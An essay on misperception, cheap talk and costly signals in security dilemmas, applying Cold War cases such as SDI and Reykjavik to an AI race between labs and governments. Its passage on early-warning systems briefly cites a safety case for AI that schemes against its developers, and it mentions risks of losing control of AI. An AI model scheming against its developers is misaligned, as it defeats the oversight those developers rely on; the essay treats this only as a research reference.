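When a state does something unwelcome, observers can misread its motives or the situation it thinks it is in. Jervis notes in his 1988 article that it is often hard to tell afterwards which mistake was made, but that leaders usually conclude they misread the motives. Psychologists call this bias attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. Leaders tend to apply it selectively, crediting their own influence when a rival does what they want and the rival's aims when it does something they dislike.

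In 1950, as American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he believed the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. His remarks on the NATO treaty had likewise implied that only the guilty could be afraid. In the terms of the example, American leaders had set q close to zero. When China did intervene, they had already ruled out fear as a reason, so they took the intervention as proof of China's unremitting hostility.

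India understood China's position in 1950, but it saw the Chinese attack on its own territory in 1962 as unprovoked and concluded that it could not cooperate with China in future. It seems easier to see how a third country might frighten somebody than how one's own country might.

A rival that sees small stakes may assume that everybody else does too, which is a form of projection. Jervis gives an example from inside a single government. In November 1941 Washington warned General Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but Short thought sabotage was the main danger and took the warning to mean that. Washington didn't realise this, and wrongly believed he had seen intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise attack look likely. If an American general could misread an American warning, a foreign ministry can easily misread a foreign government's warning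 about a technology, particularly without seeing the evidence behind it.

Projection can also make a rival too trusting. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper thought Neville Chamberlain could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself, and so assumed that Hitler wanted peace because he did. Trevor-Roper attributed this to Chamberlain's narrow business background, which he contrasted with the aristocratic upbringing of men like Churchill. Jervis reports Donald Lammers's objection that many prominent figures of the 1930s don't fit this pattern, and adds that Churchill and Chamberlain presumably read the same history books at school. Whatever the cause, Chamberlain projected his own aims onto Hitler, which made Hitler look safer. A rival that projects its own technical estimates sees the other side as more dangerous, because it can't see why an innocent builder would be so worried.

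### Do observers assume the worst?

Jervis thinks leaders are more likely to overestimate a rival's hostility than to underestimate it. Parts of every bureaucracy see it as their duty to be suspicious. Threatening acts also get more attention than reassuring ones. For example, the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression abroad. Observers can even misread acts meant to keep the peace. Bismarck's manoeuvres after 1871 were meant to protect the status quo, but they resembled those he had used earlier to prepare for war. Most European statesmen suspected him of aggressive plans for at least ten years.

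Governments have also made the opposite mistake, giving fear too much credit as an explanation for another state's behavior. Britain attributed the hostility of Hitler's Germany largely to a fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war Israel believed that Egypt feared an attack. Jervis calls such cases rare. A rival would make a similar mistake if it set q too high.

It is hard to know how often each error happens, because historians study conflicts more than peaceful relationships. Jervis admits that we know little about how accurately states that get on well see each other. We also can't learn much from a single case. In the worked example, a rival that put the chance of greed at 0.75 might have judged the evidence correctly even if it later learned that the builder was a security seeker.

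Caution can also be sensible when the belief behind it is probably wrong. Jervis points out that leaders have to weigh the harm of an unnecessary arms race against the harm of wrongly trusting an enemy, each multiplied by its probability. This is close to the reasoning behind c/V_B. Such caution is compatible with Glaser's criticism of worst-case thinking, because a government can prepare for a greedy rival without deciding that the rival is greedy. Caution goes wrong when a government forgets that its precautions can also do harm. Richard Perle, who later became an American assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions, since at worst it would waste some money. He overlooked the possibility that a frightened Soviet Union might build more in response.

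Observers also tend to see other governments as more united than they are. According to Jervis, this is partly because they see the finished policy but not the arguments behind it. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao showing that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A rival that thinks this way may treat a company's boasts to investors as evidence of what Washington believes, so a careless executive could change the rival's estimate of q.

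### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Bayes' rule describes what an observer should conclude from a piece of evidence, but not which evidence the observer will notice. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence observers notice in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She looked at how British governments judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union, and asked whether they relied mainly on military capabilities, costly behaviour such as invasions and treaties, or something more personal.

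Leaders and intelligence services used different evidence. Leaders relied on what they already believed and on their impressions from meeting the other side, including tone of voice and mood. Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan came to see Soviet aims very differently, partly because of his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev and partly because Gorbachev made major concessions. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and did not change his mind. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan. Bayesian observers who started with such different beliefs could reasonably disagree, but each should have changed their view at least a little.

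The intelligence services counted weapons. The British Chiefs of Staff became more worried about Germany's aims in the autumn of 1936, when they realised that Germany was building for superiority and not just parity. But they kept tying the risk of war to German readiness, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. The American estimates were partly circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to work out future Soviet capabilities, then inferred intentions from those capabilities. An analyst who did this in the worked example would count the 0.4 chance of greed twice.

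These findings fit poorly with the worked example, in which the buildup itself changes the rival's mind. Civilian leaders did not treat the other side's weapons as their main evidence of its long-term aims in any of the three cases. Yarhi-Milo concludes that leaders do not always assume the worst, though some theorists say they should. A rival's president might therefore barely react to a buildup that alarms his or her own intelligence service, and might be swayed by a dinner with the builder's president that the service considers worthless as evidence. The service may never ask how high the builder thinks the stakes are.

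Yarhi-Milo did not test whether these judgments were right. The British evidence has a gap because the Foreign Office, not the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence. All her observers were Western democracies judging dictatorships, since she could not get adequate records from the other side, so her study gives little direct evidence about how leaders in Beijing would read an American buildup.

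## What words alone can convey

Hitler's private assurances to Chamberlain were what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not they are true. An honest assurance can also be cheap talk, and the listener has trouble trusting it because a liar could have said the same thing just as easily.

### Claims of peaceful intent

In the worked example, the rival initially thought there was a 0.6 probability that the builder was a security seeker. Suppose the builder now says it has no aggressive plans. A security seeker would say so because it is true, and a greedy state would say so because its plans will go better if its neighbours relax. If both types always give the assurance, the rival learns nothing from it and its estimate stays at 0.6.

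In practice a few states might not give the assurance. Suppose 1 per cent of security seekers neglect to give it, and 5 per cent of greedy states are too proud or careless to do so. Hearing the assurance would then raise the rival's belief that the state is a security seeker from 0.60 to 0.61, while hearing nothing would lower it to 0.23. So a state gains almost nothing by giving the assurance but looks suspicious if it doesn't.

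Repeating an assurance doesn't make it more credible, because a side with aggressive plans could repeat it for just as long. At a summit in Prague in early 1983, the Warsaw Pact proposed a non-aggression pact with NATO. According to TIME's *Communists*, American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda and pointed out that the Eastern bloc had been talking about such a pact for more than 25 years.

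Cheap talk works when nobody gains by lying. A pilot who radios that he is turning left has reason to tell the truth because he doesn't want a collision either. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a speaker can also convey rough information when his interests partly match the listener's. Promises can fail to inform even in the stag hunt, where every hunter prefers the stag, because a player who intends to defect may still want the others to cooperate, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out. A hunter going after rabbits wants everyone else to stay at their posts and leave the rabbits to him, so they learn nothing from his promise to stay. A greedy state likewise wants its rival to disarm.

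### Claims about the stakes

A government that says it must arm because defeat would be catastrophic is also making a claim about the world, which its rival's scientists can partly check. But the government may have reasons to exaggerate. In the worked example, the rival was much more willing to believe the builder was a security seeker if it thought the builder's fears were sincere. A greedy state would also like to be seen as a security seeker, so it has a reason to act frightened.

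Other reasons have little to do with the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could match an "AGI Manhattan Project" he said China had begun. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies can also use the rival to fight regulation. In 2024 a campaign site funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A lab can probably also recruit engineers more easily if they believe its work will decide the course of the century.

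Transformer accepts that some people who talk about a race with China are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, supported some of the think tanks it says helped shape Washington's ideas about the race. That makes its criticism of them a little easier to believe, because an outlet has less to gain from embarrassing its own funder.

A speaker may also exaggerate the danger of a technology in the hope that competitors will slow down. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes sceptics who think public warnings about AI are a way to win the race or sell more products. They direct this charge especially at Elon Musk, who kept developing AI himself. The survey's rebuttal is that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the charge. The donation is decent evidence that he was worried, but he could have been worried and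 still hoped that his competitors would stop first.

### Two labs with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when one competitor warns another. In the model, two AI labs each have a private early warning system that may produce evidence of a coming catastrophe. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that the sender is exaggerating the risk.

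The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". (Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it can get stuck.) The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. In an invented example, a lab that would stop at a 5 per cent chance of disaster without a competitor might wait for 40 per cent with one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts something similar for governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

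The second result is that a lab can destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing only the parts that make a warning look more severe. A small calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. Each test comes out alarming with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. A lab runs ten tests and shows the rival only two, both alarming.

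| What the rival sees | What it knows about the tests | Its belief that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarming results | The lab ran only these two | 50% |
| Two alarming results | The lab ran ten and always shows two alarming ones if it can | 15% |
| All ten results, six of them alarming | The lab ran ten | 84% |
| All ten results, two of them alarming | The lab ran ten | 0.4% |

Two alarming results out of ten are about what one would expect if nothing were wrong, so a rival that suspects the lab of publishing only its alarming results will hardly react. This hurts honest labs as well. A lab that got six alarming results and published only the two most dramatic would leave its rival 15 per cent confident that something was wrong, when publishing all six could have raised that to 84 per cent.

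According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is already nearly able to verify the evidence itself. The paper also uses the model to judge how easily labs could game current warning systems, and it offers a simple way to score warnings. The scoring is based on a published safety case for AI that schemes against its developers. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

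The verification result is a problem for a builder whose rival sees small stakes. A rival nearly as advanced as the builder can check its claims but probably needs less convincing. A rival that is far behind may doubt that the technology works at all, and is also the least able to repeat the tests.

When someone could prove a claim but stays silent, others may suspect the claim is false. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom about firms that can prove how good their products are. Customers assume the worst about a firm that discloses nothing, so firms with good products disclose, which puts pressure on the next best to do the same. A lab that shows only two of its ten available test results invites the same suspicion. But labs and governments also have innocent reasons for secrecy, since evidence that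 a system is dangerous may reveal how to build it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced research on a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) said that the United States sought "neither military superiority nor political advantage". He also admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. But he proposed that pairing in the same speech, when he promised to preserve the nuclear deterrent and modernize America's strategic forces.

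Four days after Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in March 1983, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. *Excerpts From Soviet Statements on BMD* (ballistic missile defence) collects his reply and later ones. The Soviets argued that a leaky shield could not stop a full Soviet attack but might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, said in 1984 that Soviet scientists had analysed the idea and found that foiling such a shield would always be cheaper than building it. He still thought a country that had one might be tempted to strike first.

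In January 1985 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said on television that the Americans had told him they did not intend to attack. He had answered that this meant relying on "the conscience of Washington", and had asked whether they would accept such a statement from Moscow if the roles were reversed. By his account, they said nothing.

Reagan also offered to share the technology. He made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. Reagan repeated the offer at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of 11 October, he said that SDI was not meant for attacking the Soviet Union and that a first strike was not America's objective. He proposed a treaty that would eliminate ballistic missiles and commit the United States to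 sharing the benefits of its defences. He also reminded Gorbachev that America had once been the only country with nuclear weapons, and said, "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't."

Gorbachev replied that he could not take seriously Reagan's offer to share the technology. The United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, he said, and handing over advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

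This exchange suggests that the assurance failed because Gorbachev doubted the American government would ever share, judging by what it was refusing to sell at the time. He did not accuse Reagan of lying. The Los Angeles Times' *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says* (1986) reports that after the summit he called Reagan a virtual prisoner of the "military-industrial complex" but added that the two of them could still work together. Soviet leaders had also rejected the claim of defensive purpose, at least in public, and Gorbachev had called it a fairy tale for the gullible in 1985. But even a Soviet leader who came to trust Reagan would have had no reason to expect a later president to keep the promise to share.

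The timing made this worse, because the United States would have had to keep its promise to share SDI only after the shield worked, when it would have least needed Soviet goodwill. In a model by Patell and Guest, a state also gains a decisive strategic advantage first and only then chooses whether to use it against its rival. Reagan answered the next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, that America would share out of self-interest, because a technology that everybody had would threaten nobody. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, had disputed that premise in 1984, arguing that space defences on both sides would be more dangerous than on one, as each side could then hope to gain by striking first.

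Reagan also undermined his assurance by boasting about the programme's progress, which gave a listener who feared the shield reason to fear it sooner. In 1983 he had said that a shield would probably take decades. At Reykjavik he told Gorbachev that, because progress was good, it would take less than ten years, and Gorbachev said he had taken note.

Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI was of no military concern and that the Soviet Union would respond with something different in kind rather than a shield of its own. His interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, later wrote that space defence was a "neuralgic point" for the Soviet side. Gorbachev may have been playing down the stakes so that Reagan would not demand larger concessions in return for limiting the programme.

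Gorbachev did ask for more than verbal assurances. In the final session, recorded in the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), he proposed that both countries stay for ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and test space-based parts only in laboratories. Reagan accepted the ten-year commitment but not the laboratory restriction, and the talks collapsed. Jack Matlock, an adviser to Reagan, later argued that the restriction would hardly have affected research at such an early stage.

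Reagan asked in that session what objection there could be to defences after the missiles were gone, "unless something is being hidden". He was repeating Acheson's mistake over the NATO treaty by treating a Soviet objection as a sign of guilt.

### Speaking to several audiences at once

At Reykjavik, Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and Gorbachev said he could not go before the Soviet people with a weakened missile treaty. Reagan's promise tied him to SDI but did not make sharing it with Moscow more likely. American voters might have punished him for dropping the programme, but it is hard to imagine them punishing a later president for refusing to share it.

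The 1983 speech, too, was aimed largely at Americans. TIME's *Reagan for the Defense* described Reagan as balancing two competing messages, that the United States must rearm and that its intentions were peaceful. He wanted Congress to pass a $274 billion defence budget and wanted to weaken the movement for a nuclear freeze. About 80 per cent of the speech, which the Soviets also heard, made the case for rearming, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). It seems to have worked at home. The Center for History and New Media writes that Reagan sold his dream to Congress and much of the public, and drew many people away from the freeze.

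Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second audience can make a speaker more or less credible. A company that tells foreign rivals in private that its lead will be modest is hard to believe, because it has no reason to say anything else. The statement is more believable in public, where investors can hear it and sell their shares. But a speaker who would have been truthful with one listener alone may say something vague or false because another is listening.

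In AI, statements made for a home audience reach rivals within hours. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). For an American audience this was a reason to keep building, but officials in Beijing could take it to mean that Washington would not slow down whatever they did. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

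### Can a rival know intentions at all?

Some scholars think better wording would never have helped Reagan, because great powers cannot know each other's intentions. The best-known statement of this view, John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starts from the premise that observers can count missiles but cannot inspect intentions, which exist only in leaders' minds. Charles Glaser replies in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state doesn't need certainty and can act on its best estimate of a rival's motives. These estimates vary from one state to another. Washington does not plan against British nuclear weapons as it does against Russian ones, though it can't inspect British leaders' minds either.

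Sebastian Rosato makes the pessimist case more fully in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15). He argues that the indirect evidence optimists rely on, such as a state's ideology, arms policy and past behaviour, is all too ambiguous to give a great power confidence in a peer's benign intentions. This premise is weaker than it sounds, because ambiguous evidence can still change a rival's estimate. A signal sent by two-thirds of security seekers and only a third of greedy states would raise the rival's confidence that it faces a security seeker from 0.60 to 0.75 in the worked example.

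The pessimists' best premise is probably that intentions change. An American president who read Gorbachev correctly in 1986 would still have known little about who would govern in Moscow in 2000. Glaser's approach can't remove this doubt, but it suggests weighing it against the harm that precautions do. Arms that a state buys to guard against a hostile successor may frighten the present government and help bring such a successor to power.

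Mearsheimer concludes that states should seek as much power as they can, since no higher authority will rescue a state that trusts the wrong neighbour. But whether uncertainty about motives justifies this depends on how much a state stands to lose. In the worked example, the rival attacked a builder that was probably innocent when the rival's stakes were high, but did not attack a probably greedy one when they were low. A rival that expects a capability to be decisive therefore has reason to behave much as Mearsheimer says, even if Glaser is right that it can learn a good deal about the other side's motives.

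Another reply to the pessimists is that private words can sometimes carry information. Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a state takes a risk when it makes a threat or a demand, even in private, because the target may decide that the state is hostile and then arm or look for new allies. A state that doesn't care much about the issue will not want to run that risk, so the demand shows that it does care.

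Trager's mechanism helps with threats far more than with assurances. It works because the listener may react badly, and a state that promises to behave well usually gets a reaction it likes. The exceptions are assurances that give something away. In *Multidimensional Diplomacy* (2011), Trager shows that a state negotiating over several issues can credibly say which one matters most to it, because saying so weakens its bargaining position on the others. Suppose Britain had privately told Berlin before 1914 that it cared about the fleet and would give way over colonies. Germany could have held Britain to the concession on colonies, and so would have had some reason to believe the claim about the fleet.

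## Costly signals of peaceful intent

Trager's point about bargaining fits a more general rule that an assurance is easier to believe when an aggressor would have had to give up too much to offer it. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that requires a sacrifice an honest sender is more willing to make than a dishonest one.

### Why a cost can carry information

The idea comes partly from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence asked how an employer can identify able applicants when everybody claims to be able. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that education does nothing for a worker's productivity. A degree can still distinguish the applicants if the able ones find studying easier. Suppose the better job is worth 10 to any applicant, and earning a degree takes effort equivalent to a loss of 6 for an able student and 12 for a weaker one. Only the able student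 will earn the degree, so the employer can treat it as evidence of ability.

Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back out, much as an army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it can't retreat. In 1997, James Fearon combined this idea with that of sunk costs to explain signals in foreign policy. A state sinks costs when it spends resources now that it can't recover whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty later only if it breaks its commitment. Fearon was writing mostly about threats, where the sender wants to prove that it would fight.

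A state that wants to reassure a rival has to prove that it is a security seeker and not a greedy state. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to a security seeker, because it can stop arming and spend the money at home. Being trusted is worth only 3 to a greedy state, because it can take advantage of its neighbour's trust only until the neighbour notices. As before, the rival starts out believing there is a 0.6 probability that it faces a security seeker.

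| Cost of the signal | Security seeker's net gain | Greedy state's net gain | Who sends it | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Both | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | -1 | Security seeker only | 1.00 if sent, 0 if not |
| 6 | -1 | -3 | Neither | 0.60 |

Any cost between 3 and 5 gives the same result as the middle row. The two types act differently, so the rival can tell them apart, which theorists call separating. In the other rows the types act alike, which theorists call pooling, and the rival learns nothing. The security seeker wants the cost to be as little above 3 as possible, since it is a pure loss that the security seeker bears only because greedy states exist.

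Real signals rarely separate greedy states from security seekers this completely, because greedy states differ in how much they value trust. If one greedy state in five valued trust at 4.5 instead of 3, it would also send the signal costing 4, and the signal would raise the rival's belief to 0.88 instead of 1. If trust led to a decisive prize, greedy states might value it at more than 5 and accept a costlier signal than security seekers would.

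In this example both types lose the same amount by signaling but value trust differently. Signals can also work when both types value trust equally but lose different amounts by signaling. Suppose both value trust at 4, and either would lose protection worth 2 by pulling tanks back from a border. The greedy state would also lose an invasion it had hoped to launch, worth 3 to it, so its total loss would be 5 and it keeps the tanks where they are. Most military reassurance relies on this second kind of difference. Burning a pile of money in public would cost both types the same, so it could reassure a rival only if security seekers valued the rival's trust more than greedy states did.

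### Kydd's condition

In a security dilemma, a peaceful gesture is usually risky because the rival may take advantage of it. Kydd (2000) bases his theory of reassurance on this risk in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other in equilibrium if they are "more willing to take risks to attain mutual cooperation" than untrustworthy players are. In an equilibrium, each player does the best it can given what the others do. Because the condition compares the two types, a security seeker can be quite timid and still send a convincing signal, provided a greedy state would be even more reluctant.

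Yoder and Haynes set out a version of the model with simple payoffs, which make it possible to check why the condition holds.

| Type of state | Both cooperate | It cooperates and the rival cheats | It cheats a cooperating rival | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 2 | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy state | 1 | -1 | 2 | 0 |

Being cheated is equally bad for both types of state. Only the greedy state prefers cheating to mutual cooperation, so it gives up an extra gain whenever it cooperates. The states play two rounds. The first is a trial, and its payoffs can be larger or smaller than those of the second.

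Suppose each state sees only a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker, and the two rounds matter equally. If security seekers cooperate in the trial and greedy states cheat, each state will know the other's type before the second round. A security seeker that cooperates in the trial has a one-third chance of meeting another security seeker, in which case it earns 2 in each round. Otherwise it loses 1 in the trial, then protects itself and earns nothing in the second round. Its expected payoff is (4 - 2)/3, or 0.67. If it cheated in the trial, it would earn 1 a third of the time and nothing afterwards, because its partner would take it for a greedy state. Its expected payoff would then be 0.33.

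For a greedy state the two figures are reversed. It can earn 1 by faking cooperation in the trial and then gain 2 more by cheating a trusting partner, but it will meet such a partner only a third of the time and loses 1 otherwise. It therefore expects 0.33 from faking and 0.67 from cheating at once, so it cheats at once and reveals that it is greedy.

The stakes of the trial must be neither too low nor too high. If the trial mattered only a fifth as much as the second round, a greedy state would lose little by cooperating, and would do so to set up a bigger betrayal. If it mattered three times as much as the second round, a security seeker would not risk cooperating. With these payoffs, if t is the initial level of trust (below one half), the trial separates the types when its importance relative to the second round lies between 2t and 2t/(1 - 2t).

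| Chance that the other side is a security seeker | Smallest trial that works | Largest trial that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The upper limit is always above the lower one, which is why Kydd could conclude, in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, that security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at the start. The more mistrustful they are, the smaller their first step has to be. But the last rows also support the critics, who call this a Goldilocks problem, because when each side thinks the other is probably greedy, the first step has to be almost exactly the right size.

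The two governments also have to agree on how large the step is, which is hard when they see the stakes differently. In the one-in-ten row, for example, a builder might offer to limit a programme that it thinks matters 0.22 times as much as the main dispute, which is inside the range. Its rival thinks the programme is mostly hype and puts the figure at 0.1. The offer then looks like something a greedy state would happily give up to gain the rival's trust, so the rival discounts it, even though the builder took a real risk.

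### Four ways to pay for an assurance

Almost everyone who wrote about costly signals after 1997 used Fearon's two kinds. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these involve two separate questions, when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost, two of them new. Quek applied the scheme to threats, so the examples of reassurance in this table are adaptations.

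| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example of reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None, the cost is gone either way | Blowing up its own missile silos |
| Tying hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | A leader promises voters never to send troops across a border |
| Installment | Later, often bit by bit | None, the cost falls due either way | Paying for years to house foreign inspectors at a missile factory |
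| Reducible | Now | The sender gets some or all of it back | Converting a tank factory to make tractors, which pays off only in peacetime |

A single act usually involves more than one of these. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A government that destroys silos loses both the money it spent on them and the ability to fire from them, and the second loss may be what convinces the neighbours.

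A sender might stop bearing installment costs, a weakness that sunk costs don't have. Quek notes that a state may then also need to tie its hands to make the future costs believable. Inspectors offer little reassurance if their hosts could expel them next month, unless expelling them would cause an uproar.

Quek's examples of reducible costs show how the same act can support a threat and undermine an assurance. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war, so they made the threat to fight more believable. A government that builds bomb shelters while promising peace is also reducing its losses in a future war, which gives its neighbours reason to doubt the promise. To reassure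 them, it would have to spend in advance on measures that would benefit it if peace held.

Reducible costs also raise a problem for assurances that they don't raise for threats. A state carries out a threat on a particular day, but it has to keep a promise not to attack indefinitely. A greedy state could convert an arms factory to make tractors, earn the money back over ten years of sales, and then attack.

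A public promise ties a leader's hands only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy, Michael McKoy, Paul Poast and Geoffrey Wallace, tested this in a survey experiment with Americans. A president lost support for threatening to intervene in a conflict and then staying out, and also for promising to stay out and then going in. The second penalty was smaller, partly because of how the public treated new information the president offered as an excuse. This suggests that voters may hold a leader to a promise of restraint, but less firmly than to a threat.

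A state can also put its reputation at risk. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro start from the premise that coercion needs assurances, because a target that expects to suffer whether or not it gives in has no reason to give in. A reputation for restraint can provide such assurance, and the coercer would lose that reputation by attacking a target that had complied.

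### What the experiments found

Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. They then read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

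| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low-cost threat did no better than a costless one. Ratings even fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. A high cost raised ratings for sunk costs and tied hands. For installment costs, the gain over a costless threat was not statistically significant, perhaps because people discount costs the sender has yet to incur. Only reducible costs raised ratings at each step, from no cost to low and from low to high.

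The first column makes these results harder to interpret. None of the threats in it came with a costly signal, so their ratings should have been about the same, but they ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone changed ratings by more than a high sunk cost did. Ratings for reducible costs rise most steeply partly because they start lowest, and they end almost level with those for tied hands. The participants were also judging a threat by an unnamed country, and they might not rate a promise of restraint by a named rival in the same way.

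Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance directly by having 321 people, nearly all Purdue undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money, with up to a dollar at stake in the second round. In each game, the computer gave players the payoffs of either a security seeker or a greedy state. It also told them the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was a third, a half or two-thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

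As the first round grew larger and cooperating in it became more costly, greedy players stopped faking cooperation more quickly than security seekers stopped offering it, in line with Kydd's theory. Security seekers sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first round was smallest and nearly 85 per cent when it was largest. Players noticed this and raised their trust more after a costlier signal. Pairs of security seekers did best when the first round was medium-sized, because signals were then both common and fairly reliable.

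In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that every pair of security seekers will cooperate in the second round, but the best cooperation rate with all levels of trust combined was just over 40 per cent. At the highest level of trust, the best rate was 54 per cent, in a condition where the players should have cooperated even without evidence from the first round. At the lowest level, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate even when the first round was a sensible size.

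These figures count a failure whenever either player defects, so they understate how often individual players cooperated. If both members of a pair decided independently, a success rate of 54 per cent would mean that each cooperated about 73 per cent of the time. But cooperation between governments also requires both sides, so the rate for pairs may be the better guide to what happens between them.

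When trust was high and the first round's stakes were 0.6 of the second's, a security seeker could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating and $0.65 by not cooperating. Yoder and Haynes compared players who cooperated when it had the higher expected payoff with those who held back. Those who held back raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate, and they guessed their partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the cooperators. This looks like a pessimistic temperament that some people have, rather than an effect of the situation on everybody. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might behave more as the theory predicts than students do, but argue that optimists now need to show it.

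In the Purdue game everyone knew what each act cost. Outside a laboratory, observers have to judge the cost themselves, partly from what they already think of the sender. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun studied this in *The Price of Peace* (2020), with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of people who needed reassurance least, while suspicious people tended to dismiss them. The same signal could therefore divide the public further.

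### Gorbachev's concessions, 1987 to 1989

The end of the Cold War is the usual test of the theory because Mikhail Gorbachev sent the West a series of costly signals between 1987 and 1989. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. To get the treaty, Gorbachev dropped his demand for limits on the planned American missile shield, which had caused the Reykjavik summit to fail. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. That autumn the Soviet Union let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in its army.

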